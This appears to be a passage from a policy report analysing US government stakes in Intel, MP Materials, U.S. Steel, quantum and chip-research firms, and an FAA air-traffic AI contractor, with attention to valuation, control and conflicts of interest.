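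The government also gave up rights it held under the old grant contract. Intel no longer has to follow the contract's workforce rules or give the government part of the cash flow from very successful projects, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27. These changes covered the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. Notebookcheck reports that the deal also removed the government's right to take that money back.

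Some conditions still apply to Intel. It cannot spend the grants on dividends or on buying back its shares, and it faces limits on expanding chip production and sharing research in certain foreign countries. If it breaks these rules, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

Intel also warned investors about drawbacks besides dilution. Money received for shares does not reduce its future operating costs the way grants would have. Other governments that support Intel might also ask for shares. Because 76% of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States, it could face foreign rules on subsidized companies.

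The stake may also limit Intel's ability to challenge patents. The US Patent and Trademark Office has restricted patent challenges by companies under government control, and lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning could apply to Intel, according to Bloomberg's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*. The office's director said the size of a government's stake does not necessarily settle the question.

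### Votes, the warrant and the right to sell

The Commerce Department must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against those the board does not recommend. It can vote freely on proposals that would breach the deal, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal, or end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could cover a lot, since that relationship includes subsidies and defense work. The department never has to vote in a way that breaks the law.

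The arrangement limits the government's influence but strengthens the directors against the other shareholders. If the government holds 9% of the votes and casts them all for the board, opponents need about 55% of the remaining votes to win. Paisner argues that the board could have issued nonvoting shares but instead kept the votes for itself. Intel acknowledged in its filing that the agreement reduces other shareholders' influence.

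The warrant discourages Intel from selling its foundry business. It lets the government buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's ownership of the foundry drops below 51%. If Intel had triggered it on the day of the deal, the warrant would have been worth about $1.2 billion. The terms have not changed, but at the share price of early December 2026 it would be worth about $9.5 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

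Intel (2025) registered the government's securities for possible resale in September 2025, but the contract barred any sale until August 27, 2026. Since then, the government has been able to sell only in broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells the shares to many investors. It cannot sell the whole stake to a single buyer.

### What the stake has been worth

Every $1 change in Intel's share price changes the value of the government's 433.3 million shares by $433 million.

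| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the deal | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| August 22, 2025, close | $24.80 | $10.7 billion |
| Record high, late June 2026 | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| July 2026 | about $97 | $42 billion |
| October 30, 2026, close | $65.76 | $28.5 billion |
| December 4, 2026, midday | $59.70 | $25.9 billion |

The values in the table include the shares in escrow. If the government never made a Secure Enclave payment, it would end up with 354 million shares, worth $21.1 billion at the December price.

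The price rose mainly because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, need large numbers of the central processors that Intel makes for data centers. According to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026), AI data centers were also buying up memory chips, which made personal computers more expensive and reduced their sales. On October 29 Intel forecast quarterly revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, when analysts had expected about $17 billion. The shares lost almost 29% the next day, their worst fall since 1974, and the government's stake lost about $12 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026).

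Intel's shares fell again on December 4, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months. Investors worried that AI companies would spend less on chips, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). If the government had also owned 5% of OpenAI, it would probably have lost money on both holdings that day.

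The government could not have taken its profit at the peak, because the ban on sales had two months left. By the time the ban ended, the price had fallen well below that peak.

### What officials have done to help Intel

Stan reports that in August 2025 Shapiro urged Intel to consider how useful the administration's support could be, for example in dealing with customers. The foundry business needs customers most. An analyst at the research firm eMarketer told MarketWatch that the foundry's factories are very expensive and that Intel still has to win large commitments from outside companies to use them.

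Trump later promoted a chip deal between Intel and Apple while the government was a shareholder. Apple would be an especially valuable customer, because Intel once declined to supply the chips for the iPhone. If the deal raised Intel's share price by $5, the government's stake would gain about $2.2 billion. (Trump's own accounts have also bought Intel shares.)

The Apple episode does not prove that the stake changed the president's behavior, because a president might promote American chipmaking even if the government owned none of it. Customers may also have their own reasons to choose Intel. Tesla, for instance, was reportedly discussing AI chip production with Intel in December 2026 as a backup in case its own chipmaking project ran late. Neither company had confirmed the talks, and International Business Times mentions no government role in them.

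### Whether the deal succeeded

Supporters point to the government's paper gain of $17 billion. At the December 4 price, its shares were worth $25.9 billion, almost three times the $8.9 billion it had paid. The gain is larger if the government would have had to pay the grants anyway, because the deal would then have added no spending and the whole $25.9 billion would be extra, apart from the rights it gave up.

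Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute and other critics reply that the gain is weak evidence of the policy's merit. They point to the wider rally in chip shares, political favor, and the stakes the government took afterward.

The figures for 2026 support them on the rally. By December 2 Intel's shares had risen 62% since the start of the year, while those of its rival AMD had risen 115% (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*). AMD's arrangement with the government involves no shares. This comparison omits the last months of 2025, when Intel rose by about half, from $24.80 to roughly $37. The deal may have helped cause that earlier rise by showing investors that Washington would not let Intel fail, but SoftBank had also just invested, and no one can separate the two effects from the share price alone.

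If political favor did help Intel, part of the government's profit came at other companies' expense. Suppose a company prefers another supplier's chips but buys Intel's to please the president. Intel's shares and the government's stake rise in value, but the customer gets a worse product or pays a higher price. The government's gain would then overstate the benefit to the country.

The critics of the portfolio are partly warning against treating Intel as typical. Intel accounts for almost 30% of the announced federal investment, and a good return on one large chipmaker is no evidence that officials chose the other investments well.

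The CHIPS Act was meant to expand American chip production, and it is not yet clear whether it has done so at Intel. Intel's data-center and AI revenue rose 78% in a year, but the company was short of server chips and did not expect new capacity until late 2027, Moadel reports. Morgan Stanley analysts expected it to keep losing market share. The government also has less power than before to make Intel expand production. Under the old contract, it could withhold money if Intel missed a milestone, but it has now paid the whole CHIPS Act grant, canceled the milestones and promised to vote with the board.

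## MP Materials and U.S. Steel: a guaranteed buyer and a veto share

Intel received money that the government had already awarded it, and the government got very little say in the company in return. Two deals earlier in the summer of 2025 gave the government much more influence. The Pentagon became a part-owner, lender and guaranteed customer of the rare-earth miner MP Materials, and also guaranteed it a minimum price. The president received a single share in U.S. Steel that lets him veto some of the company's most important decisions.

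### Why the Pentagon bought into a mine

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, drones and fighter jets, and producers usually sell the two together as NdPr. China mines over 60% of the world's rare earths, processes over 80% and makes around 90% of the high-performance magnets, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025). MP Materials owns a magnet factory in Texas and the only large rare-earth mine in North America, at Mountain Pass in California.

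Low prices had already closed Mountain Pass once. Its previous owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015, and MP reopened the mine two years later. Until 2022 MP earned more than 95% of its revenue by selling partly processed ore to an affiliate of Shenghe, a Chinese company that was one of MP's largest shareholders. In 2024 MP sold its NdPr for an average of $51 a kilogram, while Kannan and colleagues estimated its mid-2025 production costs at $50 to $60.

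A grant for new equipment would not have solved that problem. The Pentagon had given a grant to the Jervois cobalt mine in Idaho, but the mine suspended operations when cobalt prices were low. The Pentagon therefore combined its investment in MP with a promise about prices. The aim was to give the company predictable revenue even if world prices fell, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*.

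### What the Pentagon got for its money

The two sides signed on July 9, 2025. MP Materials' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, sets out the terms.

| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Preferred stock | The Pentagon paid $400 million for stock it can convert into 13.3 million common shares, at $30.03 each |
| Warrant | A right to buy another 11.2 million common shares at $30.03 within ten years |
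| Loan | $150 million, unsecured and due in 2037, to help MP separate samarium, another rare earth |
| Price floor | $110 a kilogram for NdPr, from October 2025 to the end of 2035 |
| Magnet purchases | The entire output of a new factory for ten years, with a guaranteed profit for MP |

The Pentagon would hold 24.5 million common shares of MP if it converted all its preferred stock and exercised its entire warrant. News reports usually say it owns 15% of MP, but those shares equal 15% only of the shares MP had on the day of the deal. They were 13% of the total once the new shares are included. MP has since sold more shares to other investors, and by February 2026 the Pentagon's potential holding was about 12% on the same basis.

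The preferred stock pays a 7% dividend, which MP adds to the amount it would owe the Pentagon in a liquidation instead of paying it in cash. That amount had reached $413.5 million by the end of 2025. The additions do not increase the number of common shares the Pentagon can get. From July 2030, MP can force the Pentagon to convert its preferred stock into common shares if the share price stays above about $45 for long enough. The Pentagon would then lose its right to be paid before common shareholders if MP failed.

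The preferred stock carries no votes, except on changes that would harm its special rights. As long as the Pentagon holds the stock in that form, it has even fewer votes than the Commerce Department has at Intel.

MP Materials estimated that the stock, the warrant and the loan were worth $768.6 million to the Pentagon, which paid $550 million in cash for them. The company treats the other $218.6 million as the value of the price guarantee. The Pentagon therefore received more than a quarter of the total value in exchange for a promise to spend money later.

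### How the price floor works

Every quarter, the Pentagon pays MP the difference between $110 and an average market price for each kilogram of NdPr. If the market price is $60, it pays $50 per kilogram. MP produced 1,018 metric tons of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). At about 1,000 tons a quarter, a $60 price would cost the government $50 million a quarter, or $200 million a year, which over two years would equal the price of the preferred stock.

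If the market price rises above $110, MP keeps all of the excess until its new magnet factory reaches full production, after which it must pay the Pentagon 30% of it. The table shows what happens if MP sells exactly at the market price.

| Market price per kg | Pentagon pays MP | MP pays the Pentagon, once the factory is at full production | MP ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $50 | $0 | $110 |
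| $100 | $10 | $0 | $110 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | $110 |
| $150 | $0 | $12 | $138 |

MP still has a reason to bargain with its customers, because the payment depends on the benchmark price. If MP sells at $65 when the benchmark is $60, it keeps the extra $5 and ends up with $115. It can also claim the payment on material that it stores or uses in its own magnets, but it cannot claim twice for the same kilogram.

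When the two sides signed, the price floor was more than $40 above the benchmark price in China, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). The guarantee took effect in October 2025 and brought MP $51 million in its first three months, mostly for material in storage. Kitco's *MP Materials swings to Q4 profit on US government price support* (2026) reports that this helped turn a loss of $22.3 million a year earlier into a profit of $9.4 million. MP Materials (2026) recorded another $42.3 million from the guarantee for the first quarter of 2026. Its mining and processing business earned $36.7 million before interest, taxes and depreciation that quarter, so it would probably have made a loss on that measure without the guarantee.

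The guarantee has since become much cheaper for the government. In November 2026, MP expected to sell its NdPr for about $100 a kilogram and receive roughly $8 a kilogram from the government. On sales of 1,000 tons, the government would pay about $8 million for the quarter. If prices fell back to their 2024 level, it would pay about $59 million a quarter.

### A guaranteed customer for the magnets

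MP agreed to build a second magnet factory, called 10X, and to offer everything it makes there to the Pentagon for ten years. The factory is due to open in late 2028 and produce 7,000 tons of magnets a year. The Pentagon will pay the production costs plus enough to give MP $140 million a year in earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of operating profit. At full output, that is about $20 per kilogram of magnets above production costs. The guaranteed amount rises by 2% a year.

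With the Pentagon's consent, MP can sell any or all of the magnets to other customers, and the Pentagon then shares in the profits above the guaranteed level. If the factory earned $200 million, MP would keep the first $140 million and the Pentagon would receive the next $30 million. They would split the last $30 million equally, giving the Pentagon $45 million in all. If the factory earned only $100 million, the Pentagon would owe MP $40 million.

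This may cost the government little. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, said in November 2026 that customers wanted more magnets than the new factory could make, Griffin reports. But the government has taken on the risk that demand will be weaker in the 2030s. MP also warns its investors that the Pentagon will need more money from Congress to keep its promises.

### How an owner can raise the value of its own shares

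The Pentagon can use public money to guarantee the price a mining company gets for its output, while an ordinary investor has little influence over that price. The guarantee raises the value of the company's shares, including those the Pentagon owns.

MP's shares rose by more than 50%, to $45.23, on the day it announced the deal, and its market value increased by about $2.5 billion, according to SMM's *US DoD to Become Largest Shareholder in MP Materials* (2025). The shares traded at $63 two weeks later. MP took advantage of the rise to sell 13.6 million new shares to other investors at about $55 each, nearly twice the Pentagon's price.

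| Date | MP share price | Preferred stock, if converted | Gain from using the warrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the deal | $30.03 | $400 million | $0 | $400 million |
| July 10, 2025 | $45.23 | $602 million | $170 million | $773 million |
| July 23, 2025 | $63 | $839 million | $369 million | $1,208 million |
| November 16, 2026 | $36.09 | $481 million | $68 million | $549 million |

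The Pentagon had therefore nearly doubled its money on paper within a day, largely because of its own promises. Apple's $500 million deal with MP a few days later contributed to the further rise. By mid-November 2026, the shares had fallen to $36.09, according to Earnings Feed's *MP Materials Corp. / DE*, erasing most of the gain.

The gain is also a poor measure of how the government has done overall. Suppose the market price is $60 and the Pentagon pays MP $200 million in a year. If investors value that cash at face value, the Pentagon's 12% stake rises by about $24 million, and the other $176 million goes to MP's other shareholders. The government would therefore lose most of its money if it paid the guarantee only to raise the value of its shares.

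The deal can still look good for a while. If investors expected the Pentagon to pay MP $200 million a year for ten years, they might immediately add well over $1 billion to MP's value, and the Pentagon could report a gain of more than $100 million before it had paid anything. The actual figures show why the gain and the payments should be counted together. In November 2026 the Pentagon had a paper gain of $149 million on its $400 million investment, but the price guarantee had cost $93 million in its first two quarters, and the government has paid more since.

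The Pentagon had a strong security reason to want magnets from outside China, and it would have needed some kind of price support even if it had bought no shares, so the promises don't show that it made them for profit. Taking shares let the public recover part of the value the support created. Kannan and colleagues see this as a way to defray the cost, which a grant would not have done.

The conflict of interest is more likely to matter in later decisions, such as whether to extend the guarantee beyond 2035 or offer the same terms to a competitor. Kannan and colleagues point out that a price floor for one company makes it harder for others to enter the market, though they think the effect is small because America has so few rare-earth producers. MP's competitors publicly welcomed the deal and asked for more government intervention. Owning part of MP has not stopped the government from also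 taking a stake in Vulcan Elements, a rival magnet maker.

### Control through contracts

The Pentagon's real influence over MP comes from the conditions in its contracts. To comply, MP stopped selling to China in July 2025, although a Chinese distributor had historically bought most of its output. MP cannot sell NdPr or magnets to buyers on a restricted list, or knowingly issue more than 14.9% of its common stock to investors from countries the Pentagon has not approved. It must also keep products the Pentagon identifies as a national security priority.

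MP must also make its best reasonable efforts to construct the new factory, triple the planned capacity of the existing one to 3,000 tons and start separating samarium, using up to $600 million of its own cash. If MP breaks the agreements, the Pentagon can end them, demand early repayment of the loan or seek damages. A shareholder with 15% of the votes could not normally impose any of these terms alone.

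By the fall of 2026 the plan was making progress. NdPr production had risen 41% in a year, and MP expected to ship its first finished magnets to General Motors before the end of the year and to start supplying Apple in 2027. The supply of heavy rare earths, which let magnets work at high temperatures, is a harder problem. Kannan and colleagues estimated that MP's planned yearly total of 10,000 tons of magnets could need 50 to 1,000 tons of them. They expected Mountain Pass to yield less than 20 tons of dysprosium, one of the most important. MP was due to begin commercial production of dysprosium and terbium in late 2026, but it will also need recycled material and ore from other mines, which a price floor for NdPr does nothing to provide.

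### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel without investing any money, by using its power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

Japan's Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel in late 2023. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and both Trump and his Democratic rivals campaigned against it in 2024, when U.S. Steel's home state of Pennsylvania was the most contested in the election. President Biden blocked the sale in January 2025. According to Spotlight PA (2025), Nippon had to improve its terms because the purchase risked staying blocked for good. It promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel's plants by 2028 and accepted the golden share. Trump changed his mind once in office and approved the purchase in June 2025.

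The approval came with a national security agreement between the government and the two companies. It required U.S. Steel to issue the share to the president or a person he chooses, the law firm Weil explains in Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. The holder can appoint one independent director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also published a list of decisions that need the president's consent, which Fortune (2025) reported. Without it, U.S. Steel cannot:

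- move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or change its name
- reincorporate abroad
- transfer production or jobs outside the United States
- close factories
- reduce or delay $14 billion of planned investment

The share appears to carry no significant claim on profits. U.S. Steel issued it as a single share of a special class of preferred stock, and the rights Lutnick and the company publicized concern control. Nippon owns the business and takes its profits and losses.

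David Plotinsky, a lawyer who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. Golden shares are more familiar abroad. Britain, Brazil and China have used them to keep some influence over defense, aviation and infrastructure companies after privatizing them, according to Fortune (2025). Some American progressives have since become interested in golden shares too.

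### Who holds the veto

The charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025 names Trump personally and requires written consent from him or his representative while he is president, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. When he leaves office, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that a White House official gave CNBC a different account of the succession, in which future presidents could use the veto themselves or choose someone to hold the share. The two accounts may not differ much in practice, since a president appoints the heads of both departments and can usually dismiss them. Still, a company's charter rarely gives a named politician a power that his successors do not receive in the same form.

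On November 20, 2025, Trump named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the powers of the veto share. Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that he held the share and that national security depended on U.S. Steel's continued operation. Kimmitt's job includes trade policy, so he can veto the company's decisions while also working on the rules that protect it from foreign competition.

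### How the administration stopped the Granite City plan

The government used its new influence within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November. The plant rolls and finishes steel slabs, and the company planned to concentrate that work at two other sites. It said it would maintain the plant and keep paying nearly 800 employees there, though they would have no regular production work.

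Lutnick heard about the plan and called U.S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt. He told Burritt that the administration would not allow the halt and that Trump would invoke the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Invokes ‘Golden Share’ to Block U.S. Steel* (2025). On September 19, the company reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". A spokesperson said the company's goal had been "to maintain flexibility", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

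The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", Transport Topics (2025) reports, although several headlines said Trump had used the share. Nikki Budzinski, who represents the area in Congress, also credited public pressure. The threat was probably decisive, because U.S. Steel backed down soon after the call, but the company never tested whether the veto covered its plan. It could have argued that a plant had not closed if its building was maintained and its workers were still paid.

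### Jobs and security against political control

Supporters of the golden share argue that a foreign owner might close American plants that the country would need in a war, or move the work abroad. A veto guards against this without costing taxpayers anything. It also makes Nippon's promises easier to enforce, because the government can refuse consent in advance instead of going to court after a plant has shut. The share also helped Nippon win approval for a purchase that Biden had prohibited, which came with promises of new investment and technology for U.S. Steel. Trump defended the purchase as a way to preserve steel jobs, according to The Japan Times (2025).

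Granite City supports the jobs argument less clearly than it first appears. U.S. Steel had promised to keep paying the workers, but nobody knows for how long, and companies rarely pay idle workers indefinitely. The security argument is also uncertain. The company wanted to process the slabs at its other plants, so stopping at Granite City would not by itself have moved production abroad. But keeping the plant running preserves skills and spare capacity, which could matter in an emergency.

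Critics object that the president can now overrule business decisions for political reasons. He could protect a plant in a swing state and let a similar one close elsewhere, and the company would struggle to prove why. Some analysts told Fortune that investors may have to account for political risk, including presidential intervention, when valuing a company. Foreign buyers might offer less for other American companies if they expect similar conditions.

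The veto also gives the government power over U.S. Steel without a share of the losses its decisions may cause. If running an unneeded plant lost $100 million a year, a government with 10% of the shares would bear $10 million of that loss. At U.S. Steel, Nippon would bear all of it. Officials therefore have no profit motive to favor U.S. Steel, but they also have no financial reason to stop protecting a hopeless plant.

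### What a percentage leaves out

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its control. The U.S. government took 9.9% of Intel and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It has no ordinary votes at MP, but its contracts determine who can buy MP's products and what MP has to build. It owns no common stock in U.S. Steel, yet it kept a plant open with a telephone call. Outsiders need to see the contracts and the company's charter to judge how much power a stake brings, but the national security agreement behind the golden share is not public.

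## Stakes in quantum, chip-research and air-traffic AI companies

The administration negotiated the Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel deals one at a time, but by 2026 the Commerce Department was asking for shares as a standard condition of its research awards. That October, news outlets reported that the Federal Aviation Administration, which is responsible for air safety, wanted a stake in the company that supplies its new AI software.

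### From research grants to shares

The Commerce Department set out the new approach in September 2025, when it invited companies to apply for research money under the CHIPS Act. It warned applicants that they might have to give the government something in return, such as shares, warrants, royalties or licenses to their inventions, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In April 2026 Commerce added a type of award that invests in a company as a whole rather than in a particular research project.

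The money comes from an $11 billion research budget. Commerce had canceled earlier awards worth $7.8 billion, most of it for a national center that was to run shared research facilities and train workers. A stake may earn the government more than a shared facility would, but it helps only one company, while a facility can help hundreds of companies and universities. Asking for shares also puts universities and nonprofits at a disadvantage because they cannot issue them. GAO found that Commerce had not publicly explained how its new awards fit the research programs that Congress required.

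### Nine quantum-computing deals

Quantum computers store information in quantum states called qubits. They could eventually solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot, but engineers still struggle to reduce their errors and build them at scale. On May 21, 2026, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give $2.013 billion to nine companies in the field. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that manages the CHIPS Act awards, published the amounts in *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*.

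| Company | Planned funding | Purpose | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $1 billion | A new subsidiary to make superconducting quantum wafers | September 16 |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | A factory for several types of quantum chip | September 8 |
| D-Wave | $100 million | Superconducting computers | September 8 |
| PsiQuantum | $100 million | Computers that use light | September 8 |
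| Rigetti | Up to $100 million | Superconducting computers | September 8 |
| Quantinuum | $100 million | Computers that use trapped ions | September |
| Atom Computing | $100 million | Computers that use neutral atoms | Apparently pending |
| Infleqtion | $100 million | Computers that use neutral atoms | Apparently pending |
| Diraq | Up to $38 million | Computers that use electron spins in silicon | Apparently pending |

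Each company had to give the department a "minority, non-controlling equity stake". NIST gave no percentages, but the news summary Particle News puts the stake in GlobalFoundries at about 1%.

D-Wave's terms are clearer because its shares trade on a stock exchange. D-Wave (2026) told investors that it would issue $100 million of common stock in connection with signing the final documents, which matches the value of the planned award. Suppose a company worth $900 million receives $100 million. If the money is a grant, the existing owners now own a company worth $1 billion. If the company issues $100 million of new shares in return, the government owns 10% and the existing owners' 90% is still worth $900 million. The award then includes little subsidy, because the government has paid full price for its shares.

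Such a deal can still help a company that private investors would not fund on the same terms. For D-Wave, Rigetti and Infleqtion, the money was "closer to a survival event", according to The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn*.

Particle News reports that the government's money for IBM goes to Anderon, a new subsidiary, and that IBM will add $1 billion in cash as well as patents, equipment and staff. The government's stake is therefore probably in Anderon and not in IBM itself. If only the cash counted, the government and IBM would each own half. A minority stake for the government implies that IBM's other contributions also count, and outsiders can't easily check their value.

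The Commerce Department deliberately spread the money over competing designs. Holding stakes in several rivals gives it less reason to favor one. The same reasoning supports Altman's idea that every leading AI company should donate the same percentage. But the government would still gain if the companies it has stakes in did better than competitors in which it has none.

### What a letter of intent commits the two sides to

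A letter of intent usually obliges neither side to complete the deal, though it may include a few binding promises, such as confidentiality. When Commerce signed the nine letters, it did not yet owe the companies $2 billion or own any of their shares.

The deals became binding when the government and the companies signed final awards. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) covers the GlobalFoundries award, and NIST published similar notices for D-Wave, PsiQuantum, Rigetti and Quantinuum. IBM (2026) announced Anderon's agreement eight days after the GlobalFoundries notice. These six awards are worth up to $1.775 billion, or 88% of the May total.

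A company may not have the cash even after its award is final. NIST now describes D-Wave's award as "up to" $100 million, and The Next Web reported in May that Commerce would release the money as companies met milestones. If D-Wave issued all the government's shares at signing, the government could own them before it had finished paying.

NIST did not mention the government's shares in its notices for GlobalFoundries, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Rigetti. D-Wave confirmed the stake in a press release, which appears in The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Finalizes $100M U.S. Government Agreement for Quantum Computing R&D*.

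### Seven chip-research companies

Commerce signed seven more letters of intent on July 29, worth up to $874 million. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the money is for:

- GlobalFoundries, up to $300 million, to put optical connections next to AI processors
- Kepler, up to $245 million, for a new kind of AI memory
- Multibeam, up to $140 million, to stack chips and connect them with thousands of wires
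- Extropic, up to $75 million, for chips that use natural heat fluctuations to solve problems with less energy
- Thintronics, up to $50 million, for insulating materials
- OBSIDIA Semiconductors, up to $34 million, to detect counterfeit or malicious components
- Aeluma, up to $30 million, for materials used in optical connections

The department again required a minority, non-controlling stake in each company. It also said any final award would need "further diligence and approval", so it could still reduce or refuse the money.

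The quantum companies with final awards waited almost four months for them, and xLight waited about six. On a similar timeline, the July companies could expect final awards between mid-November and January, but none appeared to have one by early December.

### How little the public can learn about xLight

xLight is developing a light source for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Its design uses a particle accelerator. Commerce has awarded the company $150 million and will receive shares in return. Because xLight is unlisted and publishes no securities filings, outsiders know what the government is paying but not what percentage of the company it gets. New shares worth $150 million would be 7.5% of a company worth $2 billion and 30% of one worth $500 million. Both are minority stakes, but an owner with 30% is often the largest shareholder and can have a lot of influence.

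GAO reported that xLight's award includes shares but withheld the details as proprietary. It did the same for two other final awards, $500 million to SandboxAQ and $250 million to the chip developer I-Pulse. SandboxAQ will use AI to find new materials for making chips, so the government has already agreed to take a stake in a company that works with AI. However, this specialized work raises fewer safety questions than OpenAI's general-purpose models.

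The auditors were more open about companies with public shareholders. They reported the size of the Intel stake, and they valued the shares that USA Rare Earth, a listed company, gave for a $277 million award at exactly that amount. But they did not name another company that agreed to give Commerce a warrant in a change to its existing award, so the public cannot look up that company's other dealings with the government.

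If the government's percentage stake in xLight were public, anyone could work out what the company was worth, because the size of its award is already known. That would help competitors and investors bargaining over its next funding round, so there is a case for keeping the percentage secret. But this doesn't explain why the public cannot know whether the government's shares carry votes, or whether officials can see the company's private plans.

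The public also can't tell whether the investment is making money, because unlisted shares have no daily market price. After the 2008 financial crisis, a special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter on the government's bank-rescue program. Roytburg found no equivalent for the current stakes.

### The FAA's proposed stake in its AI supplier

On October 15, 2026, Politico reported that the FAA wanted a stake in Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that makes air-traffic software. *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) states that Politico's report drew on an internal FAA document. The agency had prepared a term sheet outlining a possible investment and was negotiating a warrant. The term sheet expires at the end of 2026. The FAA has not disclosed the size of the proposed stake, and neither the agency nor the company commented on the report.

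The FAA was already an important customer. In June it awarded the company a 12-year contract worth up to $875.9 million, or about $73 million a year, to supply two systems. The company beat two much larger competitors, Palantir and Thales, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026).

The better-known system is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). According to the FAA, it compares airline schedules with weather, airport capacity and other conditions to predict where traffic will build up. It draws on about 200 data streams (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). SMART then suggests ways to relieve the congestion, such as changing routes or departure times. Air traffic managers decide what to do, and the software does not control any aircraft. The second system, FMDS,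 estimates current and future traffic from flight plans and aircraft positions.

The FAA began using SMART around Washington, D.C., in September, with a 90-day evaluation and plans to expand it nationwide. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia had doubts about the system, but talking with FAA head Bryan Bedford eased some of them, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in ATC Contractor ASI* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the controllers' union complained that it had too little part in designing and introducing the system.

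Twenty-five Democratic lawmakers asked the FAA on October 9 to suspend the evaluation until it provided more information about safety tests, training and oversight. Democrats also wanted the Government Accountability Office to examine how the FAA had assessed the risks, according to Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. The lawmakers wrote their letter six days before news of the proposed stake, so it does not show what they thought of the FAA as an owner.

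No deal appeared to have followed by early December. If the 90 days began when the FAA launched SMART, the evaluation will end around December 20, less than two weeks before the term sheet expires. Officials may therefore be negotiating for shares in the company while they decide whether its software is good enough to use more widely.

### Buying a system, licensing it or owning part of its maker

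The FAA's control over the software depends mainly on its contract, though Daleo's article presents the stake as a way for the agency to gain more control over an important contractor. If an agency buys a system outright, including the code, it can hire another company to change or maintain it. With a license, it can use the system only on agreed terms and may depend on the supplier for repairs and updates. Owning 5% of the supplier would not in itself give the FAA a right to the code.

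The argument for a stake is stronger if the company keeps the rights to its software. It could then use the FAA's money and experience to improve SMART and sell the result to airlines or foreign governments, and shares would give the public part of the profits. The argument is weaker if the FAA owns the system, because the agency could charge other users itself.

### A closer parallel to OpenAI than the mines

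Judging whether an AI system is safe enough is much harder than testing the purity of MP's rare earths, which the Pentagon can do in a laboratory. Serious AI failures may be rare and may depend on how people respond to the system's advice. The FAA must judge whether SMART is safe enough before expanding it, and federal officials make a similar judgment when they review a powerful OpenAI model before its release. In both cases, caution could delay the product and lower the value of the government's shares.

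A warrant makes this incentive one-sided. Suppose the FAA had a warrant to buy a million shares at $10 each. If a nationwide expansion raised each share's value to $25, the warrant would be worth $15 million. If safety problems cut that value to $5, the FAA would not use the warrant and would lose only what it had given up to get it.

An accident linked to SMART would damage the FAA's reputation far more than a few million dollars from a stake could help the agency. The FAA already has reasons to defend the system because it chose the supplier and publicly introduced the software, and a stake would add to that bias.

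The FAA's conflict of interest would in one way be more direct than the one created by a government stake in OpenAI, because the same agency would pay for the software, judge its safety and hold the warrant. OpenAI's shares might go to a fund separate from the officials who review its models. However, SMART only advises trained staff, while OpenAI sells general-purpose models to the public.

The government already treats shares as a problem when an individual official owns them. Bedford used to run Republic Airways, and he promised in an ethics agreement to sell his stake in the airline within 90 days of his confirmation. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell complained after 150 days that he had not done so. He had valued the shares at between $6 million and $30 million. An official with a personal stake in Air Space Intelligence could sell it or stay out of decisions about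 SMART. The FAA could give up its warrant, but it cannot stay out of those decisions because it must judge the system's safety.

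## Whether the government may lawfully take and hold the shares

Unlike a private investor, a federal agency needs a law that allows it to acquire shares. If it pays for them, it also needs an appropriation, which is Congress's permission to spend money. The agencies behind the current stakes rely on several laws, and only the Development Finance Corporation (DFC) has clear permission to buy shares.

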